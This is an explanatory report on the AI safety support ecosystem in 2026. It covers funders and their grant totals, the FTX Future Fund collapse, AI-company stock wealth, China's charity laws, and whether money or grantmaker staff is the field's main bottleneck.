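# Infrastructure gaps in AI risk mitigation and the organisations built to fill them

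## The AI safety field and the organisations that support it

AI safety is work meant to reduce large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as people losing control of autonomous systems, or a state or criminal group using AI to attack others or seize power. Technical researchers study what happens inside models, test them for dangerous abilities, and design safeguards that still work if a model misbehaves. Policy specialists draft laws and standards, advise governments, and press AI companies to change their practices.

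Some AI safety work happens inside AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all have safety teams. Nonprofits do much of the rest. METR, for example, measures what AI systems can do without human help. Universities house research groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and some governments have set up their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

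Support organisations supply these people with money, trained colleagues, services or coordination. Most people who run such organisations think something is holding the field back, but they disagree about what it is. The answer affects what donors should fund and which jobs newcomers should take.

### Kinds of support organisation

People in the field usually call this supporting work fieldbuilding. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes most of its forms. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, last updated on 1 November 2026, is a digest of funders. Both publishers are themselves support organisations, so neither is disinterested.

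| Kind | What it supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Grants | Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest in the field |
| Donor adviser | Advice to wealthy people on where to give | Longview Philanthropy |
| Course provider | Introductory teaching | BlueDot Impact |
| Fellowship | Research or policy training, often under a mentor | MATS |
| Student-group organiser | Training for people who start university groups | Kairos |
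| Career adviser | Help with choosing and finding jobs | 80,000 Hours |
| Incubator | Early money and help for founders | Halcyon Futures |
| Shared office | Desks, event space and useful neighbours | Constellation |
| Event organiser | Workshops and conferences | FAR.AI |
| Directory | A public list of who does what | AISafety.com |

*Map of AI Safety v2*, which announced the current version of the directory in the last row, sorts the whole field into 16 categories, including funding, career support, research support, and training and education. It also has a graveyard for discontinued projects.

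Few organisations stay in one row. BlueDot began as a course provider and started making grants at scale only in 2026. Manifund reports that by 1 November BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15m in total, or about $7,200 each. It also runs a short incubator, and in September 2026 it took over a Coefficient Giving programme that paid people to change careers. It may well be efficient for one organisation to teach newcomers, pay some of them to switch jobs and back some as founders, but if BlueDot misjudges someone, the mistake could affect that person at several stages.

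### The size of the field

Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 1,100 full-time equivalents were working on AI safety, with about 600 in technical research and about 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

To reach his estimate, McAleese listed 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations, using web searches and an AI research tool. He guessed how many people at each worked on AI safety from its website, staff profiles and published output. The individual entries are rough and err in both directions. Apart Research, a nonprofit, appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, where McAleese had 10. The lists also mix researchers with the people who support them, since MATS, Constellation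 and Open Philanthropy all have entries.

A broader objection came from "cb", a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a post by Luke Muehlhauser ("lukeprog"), also of Coefficient Giving. Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, had extended McAleese's growth curve to May 2026 and reached about 1,400 FTE. cb expected even that to be too low, because the 2025 estimates undercounted staff at AI companies and missed academics who do relevant work, but did not have a better number.

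The complaint about companies is plausible. McAleese's technical list gives Anthropic 40 FTE, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, or 90 in all. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, warned that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner holds around 300 people, about three times as many as the company staff McAleese counted. Safety teams can therefore be larger than his list suggests and still be a tiny part of their companies.

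The missing academics probably matter more to support organisations, because a university group may well apply for a grant, while an AI company pays its own safety staff.

Other estimates differ mainly in what they count. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated about 400. More recently, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* gave "probably around 1,000" for alignment and control alone, meaning research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend and keeping them in check when they don't. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, from February 2026, gave "a few thousand" for all the most important challenges from AI. These figures can all be roughly right. The field had somewhere between 1,000 and a few thousand people in 2026, and a more exact number would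 mostly depend on which kinds of work were counted.

### How a new project gets started, and where it stalls

A credible scorecard that grades AI companies on safety is among the dozens of new projects that lukeprog said Coefficient Giving wanted someone to start. The idea for such a project may come from its founders, or a grantmaker may have it first and look for people to carry it out, which is called active grantmaking. Plenty of ideas never become projects, and lukeprog wrote that many critical gaps had drawn no good applications.

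The founders then need a first grant. BlueDot's Rapid Grants pay up to $20,000, and Manifund lists about 15 minutes for the application and five days for the average decision. BlueDot's Seed Grants pay $20,000 to $200,000 over 6 to 12 months and take about four weeks to decide. BlueDot also runs a five-day Incubator Week that can end in an offer of up to $200,000. Halcyon Futures makes nonprofit seed grants of up to $3m, but the only way to apply that it publishes is email. For larger plans, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September 2026. It offers $200,000 to $2m to start a project, $2m to $20m once the project is under way, and $200m or more when it is ready to scale.

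Although there are many funders, most applicants will not get a grant. A new initiative housed at Manifund, grantmaking.ai, funded 33 of 581 applications in a $1m round that closed in July 2026. Some funders, such as the Astralis Foundation, take no unsolicited requests. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, mostly the small, early grants these founders want, but its public database shows 20 for 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, quotes six to eight weeks for a reply and warns applicants to expect longer.

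A grant also needs a legal entity to receive it. Founders can register a charity or use fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives the money and employs the staff for them. Without either arrangement, some grants are unavailable. The Mercor AI Safety Fund, for instance, pays a researcher's institution rather than the researcher. The outgoing managers of the Long-Term Future Fund cited friction over grants to individuals, for-profits and policy-adjacent work as part of their reason for closing.

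The team then needs analysts for the scorecard and somebody to handle hiring, contracts and events. The second role may be harder to fill through the usual routes. According to 80,000 Hours, Kairos and Constellation estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows of other kinds. The team may also want desks in a shared office, such as Constellation or LISA in London, where it can meet possible hires and hear what other groups are doing. A team in a city without such an office has to build those contacts some other way.

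Within a year or so the first money runs low and the founders ask for more. Even a project that has done well may not get it easily. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked why several well-regarded groups could still use millions more, and lukeprog listed possible reasons. A group may be trying to diversify its funders, and money from anyone other than Coefficient Giving is scarcer. It may have good uses for more money that still fall below Coefficient's bar. The amount of extra money it could spend well may have grown soon after its last grant, and grantmakers can't recheck every grantee every few months. Or it may still be in the queue. cb added that some renewals go through very quickly, and that in other cases grantmakers think it's worth taking longer to improve the plans.

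A few months in a funding queue is a nuisance for a large organisation with reserves, but our two founders would have to decide whether to hire a third person before they knew if they could pay themselves.

### What a binding constraint is

A project can stall at any of these points, so listing shortages is less useful than identifying the binding constraint, or bottleneck. This is the input whose increase would raise useful output most if the other inputs stayed the same.

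Take an invented fellowship with $5m. Each fellow costs $100,000, so the money would cover 50 people. But the fellowship has four supervisors, each of whom can take five fellows, so it can supervise only 20. The number it can train is the smaller of the two limits:

fellows trained = min($5m ÷ $100,000, 4 × 5) = min(50, 20) = 20

Those 20 fellows cost $2m, and the other $3m is still in the bank. The shortage is of supervisors, so another $1m from a donor would not train anyone unless it paid for more of them. A fifth supervisor would allow the programme to take five more fellows immediately.

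Perhaps it can. If a new supervisor costs $200,000 a year, a group of one supervisor and five fellows costs $700,000, so the idle $3m pays for four more groups. The fellowship then trains 40 people and has $200,000 left. Money is now the binding constraint, because hiring a ninth supervisor would use up the remainder and leave nothing to pay for fellows. A donor who learned last year that the fellowship had no use for more money would now be wrong.

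The constraints also affect each other. The four new supervisors were presumably doing research elsewhere, so their old employers now have posts to fill. Some of the fellows will be able to supervise in a few years, so training eases the shortage of supervisors that limits it, but only after a delay. The fellowship could instead give each of its original four supervisors eight fellows and train 32 people with no new hires, but the quality of supervision might fall. This risk limits the fellowship's absorptive capacity, which is how fast an organisation can take on people or money without its work getting worse. The number of fellows trained is also only a proxy for useful output, since some fellows won't find jobs in the field and some would have entered it anyway (the problem of counterfactual impact).

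The formula assumes that money and supervisors can't replace each other, but real inputs usually can to some extent. lukeprog accepts that founders are scarce too but argues that grantmakers can find more of them by searching for longer. If he is right, a shortage of founders is partly a shortage of grantmakers. But hiring more grantmakers won't relieve it if searching mostly fails.

In a July 2026 comment on the same post, Aaron Scher considered how the need for grantmakers depends on whether money and strong applicants are plentiful. When money is short and strong applicants are many, somebody has to rank them, though perhaps not a large staff. When both are plentiful, existing grantmakers could lower their bar for funding, although handling more applications and screening out harmful projects might justify hiring. When both are short, grantmakers might do better to raise money or do direct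 work. Scher thought the field had lots of money and few strong applicants, in which case the value of another grantmaker depends on whether active grantmaking works. He had seen no evidence that would justify confidence in it. He also noted that nearly everyone thinks they need more capacity. He wanted a production function, i.e. an account of how applicants, funding and grantmakers combine to produce impact.

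People judge what the AI safety field lacks from the part of it they see. Coefficient Giving calls efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded" and wants more donors to join. lukeprog, who works there, says most of the new money is held up because very few people can find and vet projects. Others say the field lacks skilled people, especially experienced ones and generalists who run operations, projects or hiring instead of doing research. Some would look first for founders, because they think money and staff achieve little until somebody builds an organisation to use them. Those who favour shared services think small teams lose too much time to legal, financial and office work that one provider could do for many. Advocates of coordination suspect that funders and organisations waste much of what they already have because they don't know one another's plans. 80,000 Hours acknowledges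 that some critics think the field has done more harm than good so far. If they are right, removing its bottlenecks would make things worse.

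## The case that money is the scarce resource

For most of its history, the AI safety field has depended on a handful of rich people. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, still provide most of the money that Coefficient Giving hands out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another early funder, has given away money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Manifund describes SFF's main 2026 round as the first with a second funder. People who think money is the field's main shortage usually start from this dependence. If these donors don't like a group's work, the group has few other places to ask for money. Even a group they support can lose most of its income if one of them stops giving.

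### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 the charitable foundation of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give away at least $100m and up to $1bn that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. Coefficient expected to give about $1bn to AI safety four years later, though the Future Fund's remit covered more than AI safety.

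FTX failed that November. The five people who ran the fund, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned on 10 November. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that funded it. They also expected that many grants the fund had already committed would go unpaid. Reynolds (2022) reported this warning in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*.

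Grantees have to act on a committed grant before the money arrives, by making job offers, signing leases and turning down other work. Those that had done so and were still waiting for payment now had the costs without the income. Grantees who had been paid worried that the bankruptcy estate could try to recover recent payments for its creditors. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

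Three years after FTX failed, one funder was supplying nearly three-quarters of the money for AI safety, so most groups in the field had little chance to avoid relying on it. A lot of the field's early money came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to wherever they do the most good. Effective altruists may well have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, as Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare nonprofit, told the Associated Press in November 2026.

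### Who pays now

The table uses Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026. For funders that also work on other causes, the figures cover only AI safety. The 2026 figures are of very different kinds, so the last column gives the basis for each.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its own projection |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
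| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target, since removed from its site |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Upper limit for the year |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100m | Target; over $60m mobilised by August |
| SFF | $35m | $64m | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Private communication |
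| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Running total, extended to year end |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not listed | about $10m | One year's share of a €50m pledge |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Running total, extended to year end |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Money left by its predecessor |
| Sum of rows | $566m | $1,852m | |

Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit interested in AI misuse and in cooperation between AI systems. Lightcone Commons is a grant platform that opened in July 2026. The Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps and has a staff of about one. Schmidt Sciences spends Eric and Wendy Schmidt's money, mostly in universities, and the GTR fund spends money from Jan Beckers, a German technology investor.

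Coefficient's share was about 72% (409 ÷ 566) in 2025 and would be about 54% (1,000 ÷ 1,852) in 2026. Much of this drop in the field's dependence on its largest funder rests on money that nobody has yet seen arrive. If the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2026 and Longview moved only as much as it did in 2025, Coefficient's share would be about 68%.

The rows also overlap. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2m of its remaining money into the first Lightcone Commons round, so that money appears under both Lightcone Commons and the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6m over three years, and BlueDot may be passing some of it on as grants. Manifund thinks the overlaps don't change the overall picture, which is probably right for the totals.

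Funding looks more concentrated when counted by donor instead of by organisation. SFF recommended $63.1m in its main round of 2026, up from $34.3m in 2025, but nearly all of that growth came from Moskovitz, whose fortune already funds Coefficient. He paid for $29.0m of the 2026 round, and Tallinn paid for the other $34.1m.

Coefficient's own figures also need qualifying, because they count money committed rather than money spent. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published in September, gives totals for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168m for 2024 and $351m for 2025, with more than $1bn on track for 2026. Coefficient committed $352m in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of the largest grants run for several years, so a good deal of the money committed in 2026 will be spent later. Redwood Research,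 which studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave, is to get more than $70m over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to get $68m over three.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The second row of the table, for the OpenAI Foundation, is the least certain. The foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and it owns 26% of the company, a stake worth around $130bn according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). On paper that makes it far richer than any other funder in the field, but it has very little history of giving. In 2024 it granted $7.6m in total, of which Observer identifies just under $2m for AI safety. Its giving in 2025 went largely to community groups, which is why the table shows a zero.

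In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25bn to health and AI resilience, with no time frame. In March 2026 it pledged $1bn in grants over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In June Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who heads the resilience programme, wrote that it was finalising more than $130m in grants. His *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four areas for that money, which are engineered pandemics, cyberattacks on critical systems, the safety of AI models themselves, and AI's effects on young people. Only the third is fully within AI safety as the term is used here. Work on the first two would count where the threat comes from advanced AI, but most work on the fourth would not.

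By 1 November the foundation still had not published a list of the resilience grants, and AI safety groups had no way to apply. According to a September report by Inside Philanthropy, cited by Manifund, the foundation had announced $815m of commitments across all its programmes, approved more than $750m in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200m. The foundation counts approvals towards its $1bn goal, so it could meet the goal before paying out most of the money. None of this is unusual for a foundation that is still hiring, but recipients had received only a small fraction of the $25bn attributed to it.

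### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. An Associated Press story, carried by KSL and by KQED as *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, described what this might mean for charities. The shares promised to good causes come from the company, its founders and its staff.

On 18 October, Anthropic announced that it was putting 5% of its shares, worth $75bn at the listing valuation, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), the company gave large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people as examples of possible uses. The News' *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* adds that the fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic,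 that its equity cannot be used to support lobbying or political contributions, and that the plan still needed stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% of shares for each 50% rise in valuation above set baselines. Neither account lists AI safety among the fund's purposes. Even if the fund did support AI safety, the lobbying ban would exclude some of the field's policy groups.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, or $112bn at the listing price. The company also matches shares donated by employees, about half of whom take part. Overall, Anthropic says about 20% of its shares will go to the public good.

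The money behind these figures could take years to reach recipients and be spent, so none of the figures should be read as a budget. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. After that, a donor may put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction but can hold the money for years before anyone recommends a grant. Then somebody has to choose recipients, and the recipients have to spend the money. Adam Nash, who runs a company that sells such accounts, expects AI workers to give faster than earlier generations did, though he has an interest in saying so. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, also expects urgency from these donors, but finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

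It is also unclear how much of the money will go to AI safety. The Associated Press story is largely about global poverty and animal welfare charities preparing for donations. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projected that AI wealth would add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated at least $37bn using a similar method. Both estimates start from the valuations of AI companies, so their agreement is weak evidence. Nobody knows what share AI safety will get, but 2% of Berger's $40bn would be $800m a year, close to the $852m that all the funders in the table except Coefficient together expected to give in 2026.

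### What a fall in AI valuations would do

Stan's main point is that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock, and Anthropic's founders and staff hold Anthropic stock. Tuna and Moskovitz have money from Facebook, but they also invested early in Anthropic and last year moved that stake to a nonprofit they haven't named.

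An organisation could therefore follow the lesson of FTX by diversifying its funders and still be badly exposed. Suppose it gets a third of its budget from the OpenAI Foundation and a third from each of two Anthropic employees. No single funder controls it, but the wealth of all three depends on AI shares. If those shares halve, all three may cut back in the same quarter.

How much harm a fall would do depends on how the money has been promised. The OpenAI Foundation's stake, worth about $130bn, could lose about four-fifths of its value and still cover the foundation's $25bn commitment, though the foundation might not want to spend its last shares that way. A fall wouldn't reduce a grant already paid in cash, which is one advantage of the large multi-year grants Coefficient has been making. The Future Fund's collapse was worse than an ordinary crash would be, because fraud put past payments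 in doubt as well as future ones.

A crash might also come with slower AI progress, which would make some of the work less urgent, but nonprofits would still have salaries to pay. Shares can also fall for reasons unrelated to progress. The Associated Press cites high borrowing costs and recent turmoil at Nvidia, the chipmaker, as grounds for doubting how much money will arrive. Astralis is the clearest partial hedge in the table because it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees and no single donor dominates its funds.

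### Independent groups in China

The shortage of money is probably most severe in China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, says independent AI safety work there has "basically no money". It describes meeting plenty of talented people in Beijing who would have liked to do such work full-time but had almost nothing to apply for outside poorly funded PhDs and a handful of posts.

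One or two of China's 539 billionaires, who are worth $2.2 trillion in total, could fund a sizeable AI safety field, but the country's charitable system makes that unlikely. The Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and puts charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Private donors can support what the state wants, which in practice is mostly health and education. Chinese charities received about $21bn in 2023, compared with $557bn in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, while individuals gave 67% of the American one. Elsewhere, AI safety began with a few individuals funding ideas that sounded eccentric, and China has few such donors.

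Foreign money can't easily replace them. The Overseas NGO Law, also passed in 2016, requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher cited by ChinaTalk, found that many Chinese nonprofits got 80–90% of their funding from abroad before the law and 80–90% from domestic sources a few years after it.

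The state does pay for some safety work. Government-backed Shanghai AI Lab accounts for about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety. But the lab also builds models, and its safety staff compete with that work for resources. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, began in 2025 as a network of people who already had jobs elsewhere. Both do useful work, but a young researcher can't easily join either to spend three years on a question the government doesn't yet care about.

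ChinaTalk calls the main bottleneck material, and for the Chinese groups themselves it plainly is. Foreign donors face a legal constraint instead. Another $100m at Coefficient would do little for a group that can't legally receive it. The group would need either permission to take the money or a Chinese donor with permission to give. Astralis funds safety capacity in Asia, including China, and its named grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub. Work of that sort may be about as close as much foreign money can get to Chinese groups.

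### Second funders and small projects

In the West, the shortage is more uneven. The table supports lukeprog's remark that other funders' money is scarcer than Coefficient's. Only six of the thirteen funders listed take general applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, the GTR fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Coefficient also takes proposals, but only for certain kinds of work. The six expected to give about $142m in 2026, or 8% of the total. Moskovitz supplied $29m of SFF's money and planned to put about $5m into the first Lightcone round, and BlueDot relies heavily on Coefficient for funding. Excluding that money, less than $100m was available to groups seeking both an open application and a donor unconnected to Coefficient.

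Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis find most of their grantees themselves, so they may approach an established group. A new, unknown group depends on getting a grant from one of the six.

Through 2024 such people could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave $5m to $6m a year, typically in grants of $10,000 to $150,000. The fund's successor began with a seed grant of about $0.9m and is looking for more. BlueDot now makes many more grants than the old fund ever did, but its 1,181 Rapid Grants average about $3,000, which might pay for a month's computing or a conference trip but won't pay a salary for long. Its Career Transition Grants average about $59,000 but go to people changing careers. Its Seed Grants may be the closest replacement, but BlueDot publishes no totals for them.

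The $1m round that grantmaking.ai ran gives a rare measure of unmet demand. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications, but the money paid for only 33 projects, at an average of about $30,000. If all 33 were among those endorsed, 58 endorsed projects went unfunded in the round, and funding them at the same average would have cost under $1.8m. Coefficient committed that much roughly every four hours at its August rate. The reviewers' standards may have been lower than Coefficient's, and some of the 58 may have found money elsewhere. Still, the sum is so small that it's hard to blame the shortfall on a lack of money in the field as a whole, rather than the lack of a route for existing money to reach those projects.

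*We're building grantmaking.ai*, the platform's April launch post, said the biggest bottleneck "isn't money" but a shortage of people to assess grants. The platform's own round then ran out of money while endorsed projects were still waiting. Both can be true if donors hold back because they don't trust anyone's assessments.

### Unspent money

The main objection to the money view is that the largest funders have more money than they can use. lukeprog wrote in May 2026 that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have granted usually sit in an account for another year. Four months and several hundred million dollars later, Coefficient still said staff time was its main constraint. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, Favaloro, who made its technical AI safety grants, said that a lack of grantmaking staff had held them back. He added that when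 his team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

Coefficient's recent record weakens the objection somewhat. On its own figures, its commitments are set to grow about sixfold in two years. It achieved this partly by cutting approval steps, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, it approved $10m for him to start an institute that will draw mathematicians into AI safety. It also made much larger grants. Its grants to Redwood, Epoch and Tsimerman, plus $160m for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, total more than $300m. So a large funder can spend more by giving more to teams it already trusts. That approach doesn't help the 58 projects above, and Coefficient says it will keep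 refusing many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

Money may also be scarce now even if it will be plentiful later. Coefficient argues that a dollar today is worth more to organisations than a dollar in two years because they need time to hire and plan, and it wants the field to grow before the new donors arrive. This plan depends on those donors arriving roughly on time and caring about AI safety. A group that doubles its staff on a two-year grant in 2026 will need someone to renew the grant in 2028. If Anthropic's employees have given their shares to malaria charities by then, or the shares have halved in value, the group will have to ask Coefficient for funding again.

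## The case that grant evaluators are the scarce resource

When that group goes back to Coefficient, a grantmaker has to read the request, check what the last grant achieved and persuade colleagues to pay for the next one. lukeprog, who leads Coefficient's AI governance and policy team, says it has far too few people to do this. His post making this case was also a job advertisement. Many of those who agree with him make grants themselves or used to. They know the work better than most of their critics, but they also have reasons to think it important.

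### lukeprog's argument

The argument starts from how much philanthropic funding could grow. Lukeprog wrote that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety over the next several years, through grants and investments. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, an August 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours, gives a best guess of under $5bn for all philanthropic funding of the field up to then.

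Much of the new money depends on AI shares keeping their value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked a few informed people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose perhaps 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One replied that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had estimated 10%, and that they would have guessed higher. But Coefficient alone expected to grant about $1bn in 2026, so lukeprog's argument doesn't depend on all the other money arriving.

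He then says that very few people can find and vet projects. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), Julian Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders, advisers and similar roles. Hazell, who had just left lukeprog's team to join the Astralis Foundation, spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it.

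lukeprog estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30m in their first year, and plausibly more than $100m. This is believable, since the funders listed in the previous section expected to give $1,852m in 2026, which is $31m per grantmaker if there are 60 and $62m if there are 30. Coefficient raises that average, though, and 80,000 Hours warns that a junior grantmaker elsewhere probably won't move $30m.

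If all this is right, an unfilled grantmaking post is a serious problem. Coefficient often ends a hiring round with fewer new people than it planned, and lukeprog says the money a missing grantmaker would have moved is usually delayed by another year. The delay matters because Coefficient thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, and a project that starts a year late would miss a good part of that time.

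Coefficient has acted as if it were short of staff. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it warned applicants to a call for AI governance proposals that it might have to pause the call if staff couldn't assess the proposals properly. By May 2026 lukeprog's team had closed a call for proposals so that staff could do other work. Hazell regularly saw proposals that plausibly deserved funding get rejected, or wait longer than they should have, mostly because nobody had time for them. He also thinks donors give more readily when someone can vet projects for them, so hiring a grantmaker may also bring in more money.

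### What grantmakers do all day

A grantmaker judging a proposal has to decide whether the project would matter if it succeeded and whether the applicants could make it succeed. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers rarely do a full cost-effectiveness calculation. They rely mostly on rules of thumb, instinct, colleagues' opinions and the results of similar grants, and make rough calculations for narrower questions such as a bill's chance of passing.

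Judging people takes a different sort of work. Applicants present themselves well, so the grantmaker also talks to former colleagues and neutral experts. 80,000 Hours gives a composite example of an applicant whose last project fell apart because they screamed at their staff. The applicant has since had anger management training and seems to get on with their new team. A grantmaker has to decide how much the old behaviour should count and how to monitor the applicant if the grant goes ahead, and knowledge about AI isn't enough to settle either question.

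The grantmaker can also change the proposal. Hazell describes asking for a larger budget for one part of the work and a smaller one for another, suggesting a hire the applicant hadn't considered, or making the second half of a grant depend on milestones. If the result looks good, the grantmaker writes a recommendation for senior colleagues, who have less time and know less about the subject.

Hazell guessed that he spent a third of his time at Coefficient on work other than making grants. He advised grantees on strategy, helped hire and train colleagues, introduced people who might work together, and wrote memos about what Coefficient should prioritise. This work is hard to see from outside, and a count of grants per grantmaker leaves it out.

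### Active and passive grantmaking

Passive grantmaking means assessing the proposals that arrive. Active grantmaking takes longer because the grantmaker has to find a gap, design a project and recruit a founder before starting the usual investigation. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, describes a common failure in which the grantmaker persuades someone to apply, discovers during the assessment that they're the wrong person, and has to turn them down. Both have wasted their time, and the grantmaker has to start the search again.

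Starting a new organisation can take a grantmaker far more time per dollar than renewing a grant. In a hypothetical example, renewing a $5m grant takes 40 hours, or 8 hours per $1m. Starting a $1m organisation takes 100 hours to identify the gap and plan the project, 100 hours to approach ten possible founders, and 40 hours to investigate the one who says yes. That is 240 hours, or 30 times as long per dollar.

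| Use of 1,200 hours | Renewals | New organisations | Total moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals only | $150m | $0 | $150m |
| New organisations only | $0 | $5m | $5m |
| One-fifth renewals, four-fifths new organisations | $30m | $4m | $34m |

lukeprog expects most of the extra staff time on his team to go into strategy and active grantmaking, so a new hire there might look something like the bottom row. His $30m could then be correct and still be a poor measure of what the hire adds. Nearly all the money would come from renewals, some of which a colleague might have handled anyway, while the case for hiring would rest mostly on four new organisations worth $4m. New organisations can be much larger than this, of course, as Resolution is.

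Whether active grantmaking works therefore matters more than how much money a grantmaker distributes. Scher asked the same question, and there is little public evidence to answer it. Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. It had already considered the idea, and his advice and a Coefficient grant led it to go ahead. Catherine Brewer, a Coefficient grantmaker, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and had other job offers. Coefficient gave them seed money to start an organisation, and she thinks this probably wouldn't have happened with fewer grantmakers.

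Both stories are believable, but they come from grantmakers describing their own successes. Nobody has published a list of the founders Coefficient approached, including the failures. Hazell says many of the most impressive cases are too sensitive to discuss and admits he is asking readers to take his word for it.

Kim, who is helping to build a BlueDot course for grantmakers, would divide the job before hiring more people to do all of it. She argues that deciding what the field needs, planning a project and finding someone to run it require different skills. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, already pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes and $1,000 for ideas, even when the contributor doesn't want to run the project. It then helps find funding and a leader. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, wants to employ people full-time to find and plan neglected projects.

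A grantmaker with a finished plan would have less to assess, mainly whether the applicant could carry it out. Coefficient has moved some way in this direction. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, another of lukeprog's job advertisements, sought recruiters to headhunt founders for Coefficient's grantmaking teams. Finding founders may still be the slow part, even when somebody else has written a good plan.

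### Organisations that still need money

The objection with the most support came from Scott Alexander, who asked why well-regarded groups were still short of money. He named METR, MATS, the AI testing groups Apollo and Palisade, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He thought each could use another $10m in ways Coefficient would consider beneficial. The total would be $50m, more than lukeprog's minimum for a new hire's first year, and nobody would have to find a founder. Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of these groups, most within the past year.

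Only some of the reasons lukeprog gave for such gaps support his case for hiring. Staff shortages explain the out-of-date information and the queue. But a new grantmaker at Coefficient is little help to a group that wants other funders, and if a group's extra plans fall below Coefficient's bar, Coefficient is choosing not to fund them.

He declined to discuss the five organisations individually, so outsiders can't tell how much of Alexander's $50m each reason accounts for. A commenter called Larks suggested telling the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to which applicant. That would at least show the fund's evaluators where their money could make a difference.

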